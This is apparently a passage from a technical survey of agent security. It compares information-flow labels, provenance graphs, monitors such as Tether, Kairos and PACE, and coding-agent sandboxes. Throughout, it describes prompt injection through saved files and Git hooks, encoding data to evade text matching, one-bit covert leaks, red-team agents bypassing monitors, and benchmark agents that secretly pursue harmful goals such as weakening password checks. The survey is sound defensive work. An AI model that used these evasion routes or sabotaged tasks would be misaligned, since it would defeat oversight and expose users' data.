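The team tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS matched Claude Code's normal success rate and needed 0.4 user interactions per task instead of 0.9.

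YoloFS requires only a list of sensitive paths, and it protects files well against accidents. It can't control what happens to data after a permitted read. If Ana lets report.py open customers.csv, YoloFS has no label to stop the script from posting the contents, and it does not monitor the network. An agent under an attacker's control would also have no reason to reverse its own damage, so protection would depend entirely on Ana's review at the end.

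### Two views of one file

*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for personal agents that run on the user's own computer, and focuses on what the agent reads back. Suppose an agent summarises market news and saves the summary in report.md. A dual-LLM system keeps the news out of the planning model by giving it a variable in place of the text. But the saved file contains the real text, and when the agent opens it the next day, any instruction hidden in the news reaches the planning model as if it were trusted.

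DualView keeps two versions of the file. People and ordinary programs see the real text, while the agent sees the variable, even after saving and reopening the file. Flowsh lets the agent read the file but makes its label untrusted, which may block a later step. DualView's planning model never reads the text, so the injection can't mislead it, but the model also can't use the text to decide what to do next. In tests, DualView blocked every injection, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. DualView doesn't monitor what programs do after the shell starts them, so it complements a system like Flowsh but can't replace it.

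### Postponing the decision

Flowsh decides about file changes at the end of each command, which is sometimes too early. Suppose a web guide tells an agent to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs before every commit. Many legitimate guides do the same, and installing the hook doesn't show whether it is malicious. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can delay the decision. It runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and stages the hook while the agent continues. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send Ana's private key to a stranger. Kairos blocks the request and discards the hook based on this evidence.

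Kairos can also hold back some network requests. If the agent only needs a confirmation in reply, Kairos gives it a substitute and sends the real request later. If the agent needs the real answer, as when fetching a page, Kairos has to decide at once whether to send the request. A written policy handles the clear cases, and a separate language model or a person decides the rest.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when nobody attacked. A stricter version that refused every unclear case completed only 42.7%, with about the same number of successful attacks. Postponement and the second model therefore about doubled the share of completed tasks on this benchmark, without a measurable increase in successful attacks. In a harder test, where an attacker rewrote each injection up to six times, attacks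 succeeded in 8.8% of cases. These attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, and the second model mistook those instructions for the user's own. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these tests did not involve real files or shell commands.

Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. It has no access to what happens inside the virtual machine, so it works out where data came from by comparing text. If a value in an outgoing request doesn't match anything from a trusted source, Kairos treats the request as unclear, which errs on the side of caution. A missed match is unsafe when the data is secret, because Kairos recognises customer data only if some of the file's text appears in the request, ignoring differences in spaces and capital letters. A script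 that encodes customers.csv before sending it leaves no text to match, and a legitimate report.py that reduces the file to a single total may also leave none. If Ana's request named the site, Kairos could release either output without prompting anyone. Flowsh labels the command as soon as it opens the file, so encoding the data makes no difference.

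## Can a command's meaning be recovered from its system calls?

Flowsh gives each command a single label, which is hard to evade but doesn't distinguish between the programs the command runs. Suppose Ana's agent has read a web page and then runs one command that backs up customers.csv and uploads prices.csv to a public site. The backup makes the whole command confidential, so Flowsh blocks the upload, even though the program uploading prices.csv never opened customers.csv.

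A log of *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel, is detailed enough to tell the two programs apart. Security researchers have long used such logs to detect malware, and *A Planning Approach to Monitoring Behavior of Computer Programs* (2017) describes several systems that reconstructed a program's behaviour from low-level events. Tether, published by Sistla and colleagues in November 2026, uses the log to work out where data went.

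### From system calls to eleven actions

Tether has two parts. The first, Isolate, stages a command's file changes, records its system calls with the Linux tool strace, and routes its network traffic through a proxy. It then translates the record into a short list of *abstract actions*, such as "copy this file to that one". The second is a monitor that checks each abstract action against a policy and updates the labels. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes; otherwise, it discards them. The proxy holds each network request until the monitor has checked everything the command has done so far.

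Isolate keeps a list of sources for each process. It adds every file that the process reads, and passes the list to any downstream process, for example through a pipe. When a process changes a file, Isolate reports a "write" if the list is empty, a "copy" if it holds one file and a "concatenate" if it holds several. When a process prints something, Isolate assumes the agent will read it and reports a "read" of every file on the list.

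The monitor stores a label for each file and site, and a context label for the agent. The eleven abstract actions change the labels as follows:

| Abstract action | When Isolate reports it | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| read | File data reaches the agent | The file's label joins the context label |
| recvNet | A site's reply reaches the agent | The site's label joins the context label |
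| write | A process with no sources changes a file | The context label joins the file's label |
| create | A process makes a new file or folder | The contents get the context label; the name and other details also get the sources' labels |
| delete | A process removes a file | The file's label resets to the least strict one |
| copy | A process with one source overwrites a file | The file gets the source's label |
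| concatenate | A process with several sources changes a file, or adds to its contents | The file gets the join of the sources' labels |
| downloadNet | A process saves a site's reply to a file | The file gets the site's label |
| uploadNet | A process with sources sends data out | No change |
| sendNet | A process with no sources sends data out | No change |
| escalatePrivilege | A process gains administrator rights | No change, but the monitor records the new rights |

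### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Take the example from Sistla and colleagues of the status report that an agent overwrites with an inventory. The inventory, servers.csv, is labelled Sensitive, and report.txt is labelled Public. The policy allows an upload only if the file and the agent's context are both public. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Decision | Label on report.txt afterwards |
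|---|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt with `curl` | uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com) | Allow | Public |
| `cp servers.csv report.txt` | copy(servers.csv, report.txt) | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload report.txt with `curl` | uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com) | Deny | Sensitive |

The two uploads produce identical abstract actions and differ only in the stored label. `cp` prints nothing, so the inventory never entered the agent's context, and the agent can still upload other public files.

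One rule is enough however many temporary files the agent puts between the inventory and the report, because each copy passes the label on. Rules that search a log of past events need a separate pattern for each route. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison with Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about an agent's earlier tool calls. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

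m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three ways and four copies already require 120, and a chain of five copies would get past all of them.

Tether can also lower a file's label. If the agent copies a public template over report.txt, the file becomes public again and the agent can upload it. Flowsh would join the template's label with the old one, so the file would stay confidential permanently. Tether's rule is more useful, but it depends on Isolate correctly detecting that none of the old contents survived.

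### One list of sources per process

Tether keeps a separate list for each process, so it can allow the command that Flowsh blocked. The process that makes the backup has customers.csv on its list, while the process that uploads the prices has only prices.csv. Tether also tracks the order of events within a process. If a script writes a file before opening customers.csv, that file keeps its public label, whereas Flowsh gives every changed file the command's final label.

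Tether is no more precise than Flowsh about what happens inside a process. When report.py opens both files and posts a total, Isolate reports an upload of each file on the list, and the policy denies the upload of customers.csv. The harmless version, which computes its total from the prices alone, makes the same system calls, so the policy denies its upload too.

The extra precision weakens security, because processes can influence each other without passing data that Isolate tracks. For example, a program can copy a confidential file and then succeed or fail depending on its contents. The shell can use that result to decide whether to start the next program. Under the published rules, the second program has no confidential source, so its request could go through and reveal one bit. Flowsh's shared label covers both programs. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether, which enforces safety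 properties on single runs, can't guarantee noninterference or fully control implicit flows.

Kim and colleagues object on practical grounds that the Tether paper does not explain how labels survive a restart of the monitor or how a user would approve an exception to a rule. Flowsh handles both restarts and exceptions.

### What the Lean proofs establish

The policy for Tether's experiments has 24 rules and long lists of protected paths and permitted hosts. A policy of that size could easily have gaps. Sistla and colleagues therefore wrote the policy language inside Lean, so that the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about.

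Some of the proofs concern the language itself. A new permissive rule can't override an existing denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and an action that the monitor denies doesn't change any labels. Others concern the specific policy. A developer states a condition that must never occur, and a language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to it. If the condition can occur, the model looks for a sequence that leads to it. The model may make mistakes, but Lean accepts only correct proofs.

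The proof that secrets stay out of the agent's context shows how this can cover runs of any length. The policy has four confidentiality levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Suppose the context label starts no higher than Sensitive.

1. Only "read" and "recvNet" can raise the context label.
2. The policy denies both actions if the source is Secret.
3. A permitted action therefore joins the context label with something no higher than Sensitive, so the result is no higher than Sensitive either.
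4. The same argument applies to the next action, and to every action after that.

The team proved seven such invariants for every possible starting state. For instance, Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data goes only to local hosts and the application's own services. An agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights.

These guarantees depend on the labels someone has assigned. In the benchmark policy, any file or site without a labelling rule counts as public and trusted, so a password in an unlisted file could be sent anywhere. Flowsh's default label for such files was stricter.

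### Testing the translation

The proofs cover sequences of abstract actions and hold for a real machine only if Isolate reports every relevant action. If a program reads a secret file in a way that Isolate misses, no "read" appears in the sequence, and the secret is in the agent's context even though the theorem is still true.

Other proofs about agents have the same limit. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a small agent framework, enforces its policy whatever action the model chooses. The proof applies to a deployed agent only if every outside effect passes through the framework and appears in the proof's model of it. A developer can plausibly arrange this for a fixed set of tools, but Linux offers many ways to move data, and Isolate has to follow or block every one. For example, it blocks shared memory and io_uring, a Linux interface that lets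 programs read and write without the usual system calls.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many randomly generated inputs. Each test begins with a random plan of file operations, which determines the correct abstract actions. The fuzzer turns the plan into a real script and chooses a random mechanism for each step. To copy a file, for example, it might use `cp`, a chain of three programs, or a system call that moves the data inside the kernel. If Isolate's translation leads the monitor to a different decision or different labels than the correct actions would, the test has found a bug.

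They also had an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around Tether on ten tasks, five that involved sending out a protected file and five that involved changing one. A second model discarded any attempt outside what Tether claims to cover. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the team had fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links (second names for the same file). Fuzzing and attacks of this kind find mistakes but can't prove that none remain, and the fuzzer only uses mechanisms that somebody thought to include.

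### Results on recorded runs

The main test used recorded runs from two benchmarks in which an agent does ordinary technical work and sometimes also pursues a hidden harmful goal. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in ten simulated production environments. The researchers replayed each run step by step inside Tether.

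Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving these out makes it less likely that the agent or an injected instruction will lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. Sistla and colleagues ran the reviewer on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

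| | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest (of 199) | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena (of 145) | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest (of 218) | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena (of 1,372) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 | 145 | 5 | 69 |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 | 142 | 77 | 78 |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 | 143 | 32 | 23 |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Auto mode with default rules blocked 91.6% of attacks and 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's policy, it blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs but missed 37 attacks, partly because it handled requests to hosts outside the permitted list inconsistently. Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer to examine scripts that the agent has written, but it did not catch attacks hidden inside scripts with either set of rules.

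Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the reviewer with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files such as the system's list of users, often during package installation. Another seven involved hosts that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag both kinds and could prompt the user instead of blocking. The other 17 came from over-tainting. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

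A false-alarm rate of 4.7% may still be too high for everyday use. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, Tether would stop about 46 harmless runs for each attack. The replay also can't show how much work an agent would finish under Tether, because a recorded agent can't try something else after a refusal.

Whether a company would prefer a model as reviewer also depends on how well the people it replaces review commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is large. A monitor like Tether also avoids the weakness of human review for the actions it can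 judge, because those actions need no approval.

### Which runs counted as in scope

The 100% covers only runs that Sistla and colleagues classed as in scope. They first removed runs that depended on services they couldn't simulate, and runs they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground, could be captured by Isolate, and had a rule in Tether for how it affects labels. They also excluded attacks that broke no rule about data flows or system access.

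The result therefore shows that Tether works when it can observe everything and its rules can express the attack. This is useful to know because bugs in Isolate or gaps in the policy could have let some of those attacks through, but it doesn't show what share of all attacks Tether would stop. The selection also favors Tether in the comparison with auto mode, because a language model can at least attempt to judge many of the runs that the researchers left out.

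The policy also had an advantage, because its shared rules were fitted to the benchmarks. A language model proposed a version, the team tried it on benchmark runs to find rules that needed work, and Lean checked that the invariants still held. The team repeated this until the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The labels and permitted hosts for each task came from its ordinary description, without information about the hidden goal. The paper reports no results on a separate set of runs, and a new project would probably produce more false alarms at first.

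Somebody would also have to do this work for each new environment. Sistla and colleagues say that practical policies for SELinux, a security system built into Linux, took the community around five years. Kim and colleagues similarly criticize Tether's expressive policy language because complicated sets of rules are hard to configure correctly. Flowsh lets the user specify only labels and the strictest label that each file or site may receive.

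### Databases and background processes

Many of the excluded runs used a database or left a program running in the background. A database server is usually running before the agent's command starts, so the trace shows a connection to the server but not which rows the server looked up. Tether could give the whole database one label, but then a query for a product name would count as reading every customer record.

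Strace stops when the foreground command ends, even if background processes are still running. Isolate pauses those processes, then resumes or ends each one according to the policy. Nothing records what a process does after it resumes.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a stricter policy that blocks both. It refuses background jobs, scheduled tasks, connections to database servers and access to the files where databases store their data. Under this policy, Tether could block the action or ask the user in 36.3% of the remaining replayable runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena.

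Intervening is much easier than judging correctly when to intervene. The same rules would stop an agent from starting a web application to test it, a routine part of software engineering. The team suggests tracing the whole container with eBPF, so that the record continues after a command ends, and adding abstract actions for database queries, so that different tables or rows could have different labels.

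### Harm in the content of a permitted edit

Some attacks don't send data anywhere it shouldn't go. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a login page, and the agent fixes it but also weakens the password check in the same file. The agent makes the same system calls as it would for the fix alone, opening and writing to a file it is allowed to read and change.

According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the remaining replayable runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena cannot be judged without understanding the content. No flow rule can block the harmful runs among them without also blocking legitimate edits.

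If a hostile web page had caused the edit, an integrity label would help, because the changed file would count as untrusted and a policy could require a person to review it before release. But in these benchmarks the agent has the harmful goal from the start. It may have read nothing untrusted, in which case its work is labeled trusted. Tether would trace the altered code if the agent ran it, but not after a colleague had installed it on another machine.

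Auto mode doesn't cover this case either. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the reviewing model, reasoning that users can inspect those changes through version control.

A classifier could read each edit and estimate how likely it is to be malicious, and a policy could then use that estimate. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, worked out how to combine such estimates safely. In their example, an agent wants to send an outside service a request based on two messages, and a classifier puts the chance that each contains company secrets at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 would let both through. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as

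0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds whatever the connection between the errors, and block the action if the bound exceeds a chosen limit. An exact calculation takes too long for a long run, so they use a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

The bound depends on the classifier's error rates, which a developer measures on test data, and it assumes that an attacker can't change them. That assumption may be reasonable for a tool that searches trusted documents for personal data, but it is hard to defend for one that detects malicious code, because the attacker can keep rewriting the code until the classifier lets it pass.

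## What do provenance records add to labels?

Suppose Ana's agent reads a web page, writes report.py and runs it, and this time the script saves its total in total.txt. Flowsh would give that file the label (U, {Ana, Ben, Cho}). A week later, Ana learns that someone had tampered with prices.csv, and she wants to know which files to recompute. She can't tell from the labels, because prices.csv was labeled trusted and public, the least strict label there is, and joining that label with another leaves the other unchanged.

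A *provenance graph* keeps the history that a label summarises. Its nodes are files, processes and network sites, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may have influenced the second. For Ana's file, the graph looks like this:

```
Ana's request ──┐
web page ───────┴─> agent ──> report.py ──┐
prices.csv ───────────────────────────────┤
customers.csv ────────────────────────────┴─> Python process ──> total.txt
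```

Ana can follow the arrows forward from prices.csv to find every file that needs recomputing. She can also calculate the label of any file x from the graph:

label(x) = the join of the labels on all sources from which a path leads to x.

Labels aren't enough to reconstruct the provenance graph, because many different graphs produce the same label. The graph is useful when a source's label changes. If Ana checks the web page and decides to trust it, she changes one label, and recalculating from the graph gives total.txt the label (T, {Ana, Ben, Cho}). With labels alone, she would have to endorse total.txt and every other affected file separately, since a U doesn't show which source caused it. She can also use the graph to answer questions that nobody anticipated when the script ran. If a customer asks her to delete their data, she can find every file that might contain that data.

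The graph is no more precise than the monitor that recorded it. It shows an arrow from customers.csv even if the script computed its total from the prices alone. A flow the monitor misses is absent from both the graph and the labels. The graph also keeps growing, while a label stays small and takes a single comparison to check. A system can use labels to decide quickly and keep the graph for later questions.

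### Recording history in the operating system

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a modified version of Linux that records such graphs automatically. For each file, PASS records which program wrote it, the program's command line and environment, and the files the program had read. A program that reads a file and then overwrites it would make the file its own ancestor. PASS avoids such loops by creating a new version of the file, so that version 2 comes from version 1.

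An attacker has a reason to forge or erase provenance records. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with Linux Provenance Modules, a framework that puts recording hooks in the kernel next to the hooks that Linux uses for access control. The framework slowed normal work by as little as 2.7%. Bates, Tian and colleagues also built a file-transfer program that refuses to send any file with a sensitive ancestor, and this check added only tens of milliseconds. Because the program examines a file's history when it sends the file, an administrator can mark a file as sensitive even after other programs have copied from it.

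Records of what agents do are rarely designed to reveal tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few reported tamper-evident traces.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which is easier to maintain because it relies on security and network hooks that Linux already has. An administrator can save space by limiting what CamFlow records, but has to guess which history will matter later.

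All three systems treat a running Python script as one node. *noWorkflow* (Murta, Braganholo and colleagues, 2014) records what happens inside the script. It logs each function call with its arguments and result, the files the script opens, and the versions of its libraries. The script doesn't need to be changed. If one function in report.py opened customers.csv and another computed the total from prices alone, Ana could probably see that from the log. But noWorkflow is a tool for scientists who want to reproduce their own results. It runs in the same Python process as the script, so a hostile script could interfere with it. Like value-level tracking, it also loses detail in compiled libraries and child processes.

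### When everything depends on everything

Linking every input of a process to every later output causes little trouble for a script that runs for two seconds. A web server may run for weeks. If it answers 1,000 requests in turn, the graph has to assume that each answer could depend on that request and all earlier ones. This gives

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

possible links between requests and answers, of which perhaps 1,000 are real. Investigators call this *dependency explosion*. Someone tracing a stolen file back to its cause would end up with every request since the server started.

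*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) reduced the problem with a tool called BEEP. BEEP finds the loops in a compiled program that handle one request per pass, and inserts code that marks where each pass begins and ends. Each pass becomes a *unit* with its own node. If the units in the server example share no data, the number of links falls from 500,500 to 1,000. When one pass leaves a job in memory for another, BEEP links the two units. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made their logs about 12% larger on average.

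BEEP finds these loops and links through test runs of the program. If two units share data in a way those runs never exercised, the graph lacks a real link. An investigator with other evidence can tolerate that gap, but a monitor that relied on the graph to approve a transfer could let a secret out. There is also no time to profile a script that an agent has just written.

The command is a simpler unit for agents. Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, so one command can influence the next only through files, websites or the agent's model.

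### Agent-Warden: processes and files

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to record what an agent's programs do with ordinary files, and marks anything the agent may have influenced. A mark spreads to child processes and through files, much as labels do in kernel label tracking. Agent-Warden adds a rule that a parent process receives its child's mark when the child ends. By design, this rule marks too much, since the parent may ignore everything its child did. But it covers a case that Tether misses, where a program reads a secret and reveals one bit of it by succeeding or failing.

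In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's model and tool calls, had no record connecting that log to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two kinds of processor and two versions of the system. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

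Agent-Warden treats a file with no mark as unrelated to the agent, so when it misses an event, it leaves an arrow out of the graph without giving a warning. It doesn't yet follow pipes, shared memory, memory-mapped files or network connections, so if report.py posted its total to the public site, the graph wouldn't show it. It also keeps the marks on files in memory, so a restart erases them. Cui and colleagues leave blocking to future work, so for now the system can help someone reconstruct an incident but can't prevent one.

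### Agent-Sentry: where tool arguments come from

Checking recipients against an approved list is not always enough to distinguish a legitimate email from an attack. In one set of tests in *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026), the same colleague's address is the right recipient for some tasks and the attacker's choice in others. The cases differ in whether the user asked for the email or a calendar entry prompted it.

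Agent-Sentry records an origin for each argument of a tool call. The agent's model reports which earlier result or user message the value came from, and whether it copied, derived or invented the value. Ordinary code then searches the source for the value, because the model's report may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. A classifier compares the resulting graph with graphs from earlier runs, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it on for further checks. A list of known values from trusted sources decides some of those calls, and a language model decides the rest.

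An argument of unknown origin counts as unverifiable and usually goes to that judge if the classifier was undecided. But one of the team's two classifiers uses fixed rules and allows any call that matches none of them, so an unfamiliar pattern can pass without further checks.

With the other classifier, which learns from examples, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks on a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, which were not in its training data, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. In many of those tasks, the user asks the agent to pay whatever bill a file contains, so even a legitimate account number comes from an untrusted source.

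Without any provenance layers, the judge did almost as well when its prompt was carefully tuned, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a plainer prompt, it blocked only 75.5% of attacks. The provenance checks made the system less dependent on the prompt and avoided most of the model calls, since only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge.

### PACE: refusing what the graph can't represent

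In *PACE*, ordinary software builds the graph, and a missing description leads to a refusal. Before a tool runs, the system does the following:

1. It saves a fixed copy of the arguments and compares each one with values seen earlier in the session. A match connects the argument to that value's history.
2. It adds an arrow from each argument to the operation and another from the operation to its effect, which a written rule may classify as unsafe.
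3. It looks for paths from secrets or untrusted text to an unsafe effect, and finds the cheapest set of new arrows to remove so that no such path remains. Since it can't change past calls and can rarely edit an argument safely, this usually means blocking the call.
4. It checks separately that the user's request authorises every effect in the tool's description.

PACE refuses a call if the operation or any of its arguments lacks a description, or if the call uses a resource that PACE can neither copy nor track by version. In the graph, an operation outside the model becomes an "unknown transition". If the operation might be irreversible, PACE connects it to an unsafe effect, so the unmodeled operation counts as a possible path to harm.

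This gives a developer two unsatisfying options for `python report.py`. Without a description of the shell tool, PACE refuses every command. If the developer describes the shell as a tool with one text argument, commands can pass, but the guarantee doesn't cover effects missing from the description or further calls made inside the tool. It therefore wouldn't cover report.py posting customer data, because the description doesn't include that effect.

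PACE treats text of unknown origin less strictly. When an argument matches no earlier value, PACE creates a new node for it. If the model wrote the argument by paraphrasing a web page, the graph has no arrow from the page to that node. Another check searches for known secrets in a fixed list of encodings, but it misses translations, paraphrases and secrets split into pieces.

The proofs cover a strict version of PACE, while the experiments used a more permissive one. The permissive version can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises its effects, even though the path that caused the block remains. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked in 48% to 100% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in 0% to 8.1% with PACE. The share of completed tasks fell by less than three percentage points.

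A smaller test with one model ran the two checks separately. The path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, because nearly everything an agent does can be traced back to some untrusted source. The check on effects alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. On that benchmark, the graph therefore added no measurable security to a check of what the user had authorised.

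### Estimating what influenced a model

Dividing an agent's work into commands doesn't prevent dependency explosion inside the model. After the model has read the output of ten commands, its next request may depend on all ten, and the context label is computed as if it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls propagating labels through language models an open problem and suggests measuring how strongly each input affects the output.

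Some methods use a model's internal *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another. RTBAS, a defence from 2025, screens inputs partly by attention. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records how strongly the model attends to each input, then uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish inputs the model used from those it only read.

Other methods need only the text. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that removes the documents with stricter labels and measures how likely the model is to give its original reply without them. If the reply remains nearly as likely, those documents probably weren't necessary.

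*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. NeuroTaint keeps a provenance graph across sessions, so it can connect a note the agent saved on Monday to a report the agent wrote on Thursday. For each sensitive action, it looks for copied or paraphrased text from untrusted sources. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral.

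The table gives the error rates. The tests differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Method | Test | Real influences missed | False alarms or needlessly strict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, set to miss 1% | Prompts from open-source programs, four models | About 1% | 34–56% of inputs with no effect |
| RTBAS's screener, set to miss 1% | The same prompts and models | About 1% | 71–85% of inputs with no effect |
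| Permissive propagation | Questions about pairs of news articles, Llama 2 7B | 22.7% of the labels it relaxed | 43.3% of labels it could have relaxed |
| NeuroTaint | 400 agent scenarios, half with a real flow | 6.5% | 8.0% of scenarios without a flow |

Xu and colleagues planted unusual names and numbers in prompts and kept the cases where the model repeated them word for word, which proves that the input reached the output. RTBAS's screener, which they had trained on their own data and ran at its normal setting, found between 42% and 77% of these flows, depending on the model, while Sightline found all 476.

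### Dropping a label or choosing what to review

A 1% miss rate sounds small, but it adds up over a long session. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls, each of which uses a secret. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one call loses the secret's label is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

The 1% figure is also an average over prompts similar to those used to set the threshold. An attacker who writes part of the prompt can look for unusual text that the classifier gets wrong. Xu and colleagues proved that an input can influence the output even when the model pays little attention to it. In their example, an input receives about two billionths of the model's attention, yet a different value would have changed the output. The four-line program leaks in a similar way, through a branch that did not run.

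*GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to an input would shift the model's output probabilities. That measure falls almost to zero when the model is very confident, even if the input determined the answer. This may happen when a quarantined model answers "yes" or "no" about an email.

The gain from dropping labels is also limited. In the prompts that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output, so joining every label was right for the great majority. Out of 100 inputs, Sightline would correctly drop about six to nine labels and wrongly drop about one. The benefit may justify the errors for a chatbot's search results, but not for a password.

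Siddiqui and colleagues avoid relying on the estimate by discarding the original reply. Their method chooses which documents to keep, the model writes a new reply from those alone, and only the new reply gets the less strict label. If the estimate was wrong, the new reply may be worse, but it contains nothing from the excluded documents. Secure multi-execution similarly produces public output from a run that never received the secret. Siddiqui and colleagues' method still has a small leak because it looks at every document when choosing which to exclude, so whether a public reply appears at all can depend on a secret.

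NeuroTaint's errors are easier to tolerate because it runs afterwards and changes no labels. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that only faintly resembled its source, for example because the agent had paraphrased it repeatedly or retrieved it from memory much later. In most of its 16 false alarms, the output was on the same topic as the source or could have come from the model's general knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows. A person could do the same review and would need to read only about half of all the scenarios.

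A provenance graph can store a confidence estimate without acting on it. NeuroTaint attaches a confidence score to each arrow, so an investigator can hide the low-confidence arrows at first and restore them if the others aren't enough. An investigator can't restore a label that the system has dropped.

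## What can be done once everything carries the strictest label?

Suppose Ana's agent reads a web page, the customer file and the salary letter, then runs a script that uses all three. The output is labelled (U, {Ana}). Trusted action blocks any consequential step based on it, and permitted flow lets only Ana see it. More precise tracking would not help, because the label is correct.

Ana can still use the script. She can run it where it cannot send anything, release a small part of the result, or approve a particular message herself.

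### Running code with no way out

A static sandbox fixes what a program can reach before the program starts. It could let Ana's script read the input files and write to one folder, without giving it network access, passwords or access keys. The kernel applies the same limits to every program the script starts. The limits hold even if an attacker wrote the code, so nobody has to know what it does.

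If the sandbox works, data can leave only through the writable folder, the output that goes back to the agent, and covert channels. The sandbox does not make that output any less secret or more trustworthy. An agent with an email tool outside the sandbox can still send the script's output to a stranger, so the output has to keep its strict label.

Most coding agents now offer a sandbox of this kind. The table draws on Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers its coding agent Codex, and the documentation for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for running other companies' agents.

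| Product | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox | Can read widely, but write only in the project folder | Off by default | Readable if they are in ordinary files |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine that contains only the folders the user shares | Approved sites only | Stay on the user's computer; the machine gets a limited token for each session |
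| Codex on a user's computer | Can write only in the project folder | Off by default | Users can block reads of chosen files |
| Codex in the cloud | A container separate from the user's computer | Off by default once the agent starts | Present during setup, then removed |
| OpenShell | Only the listed folders, fixed when the sandbox starts | Only listed combinations of site and program | The agent gets placeholders |

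The folder the agent may change needs extra protection because other programs may later run what is in it. Codex keeps the `.git` folder and its own settings read-only, so a script can't add a Git hook or loosen the agent's restrictions. Until early 2026, Claude Code loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so if the user had just downloaded a project, a hook in its settings could run before they agreed to anything.

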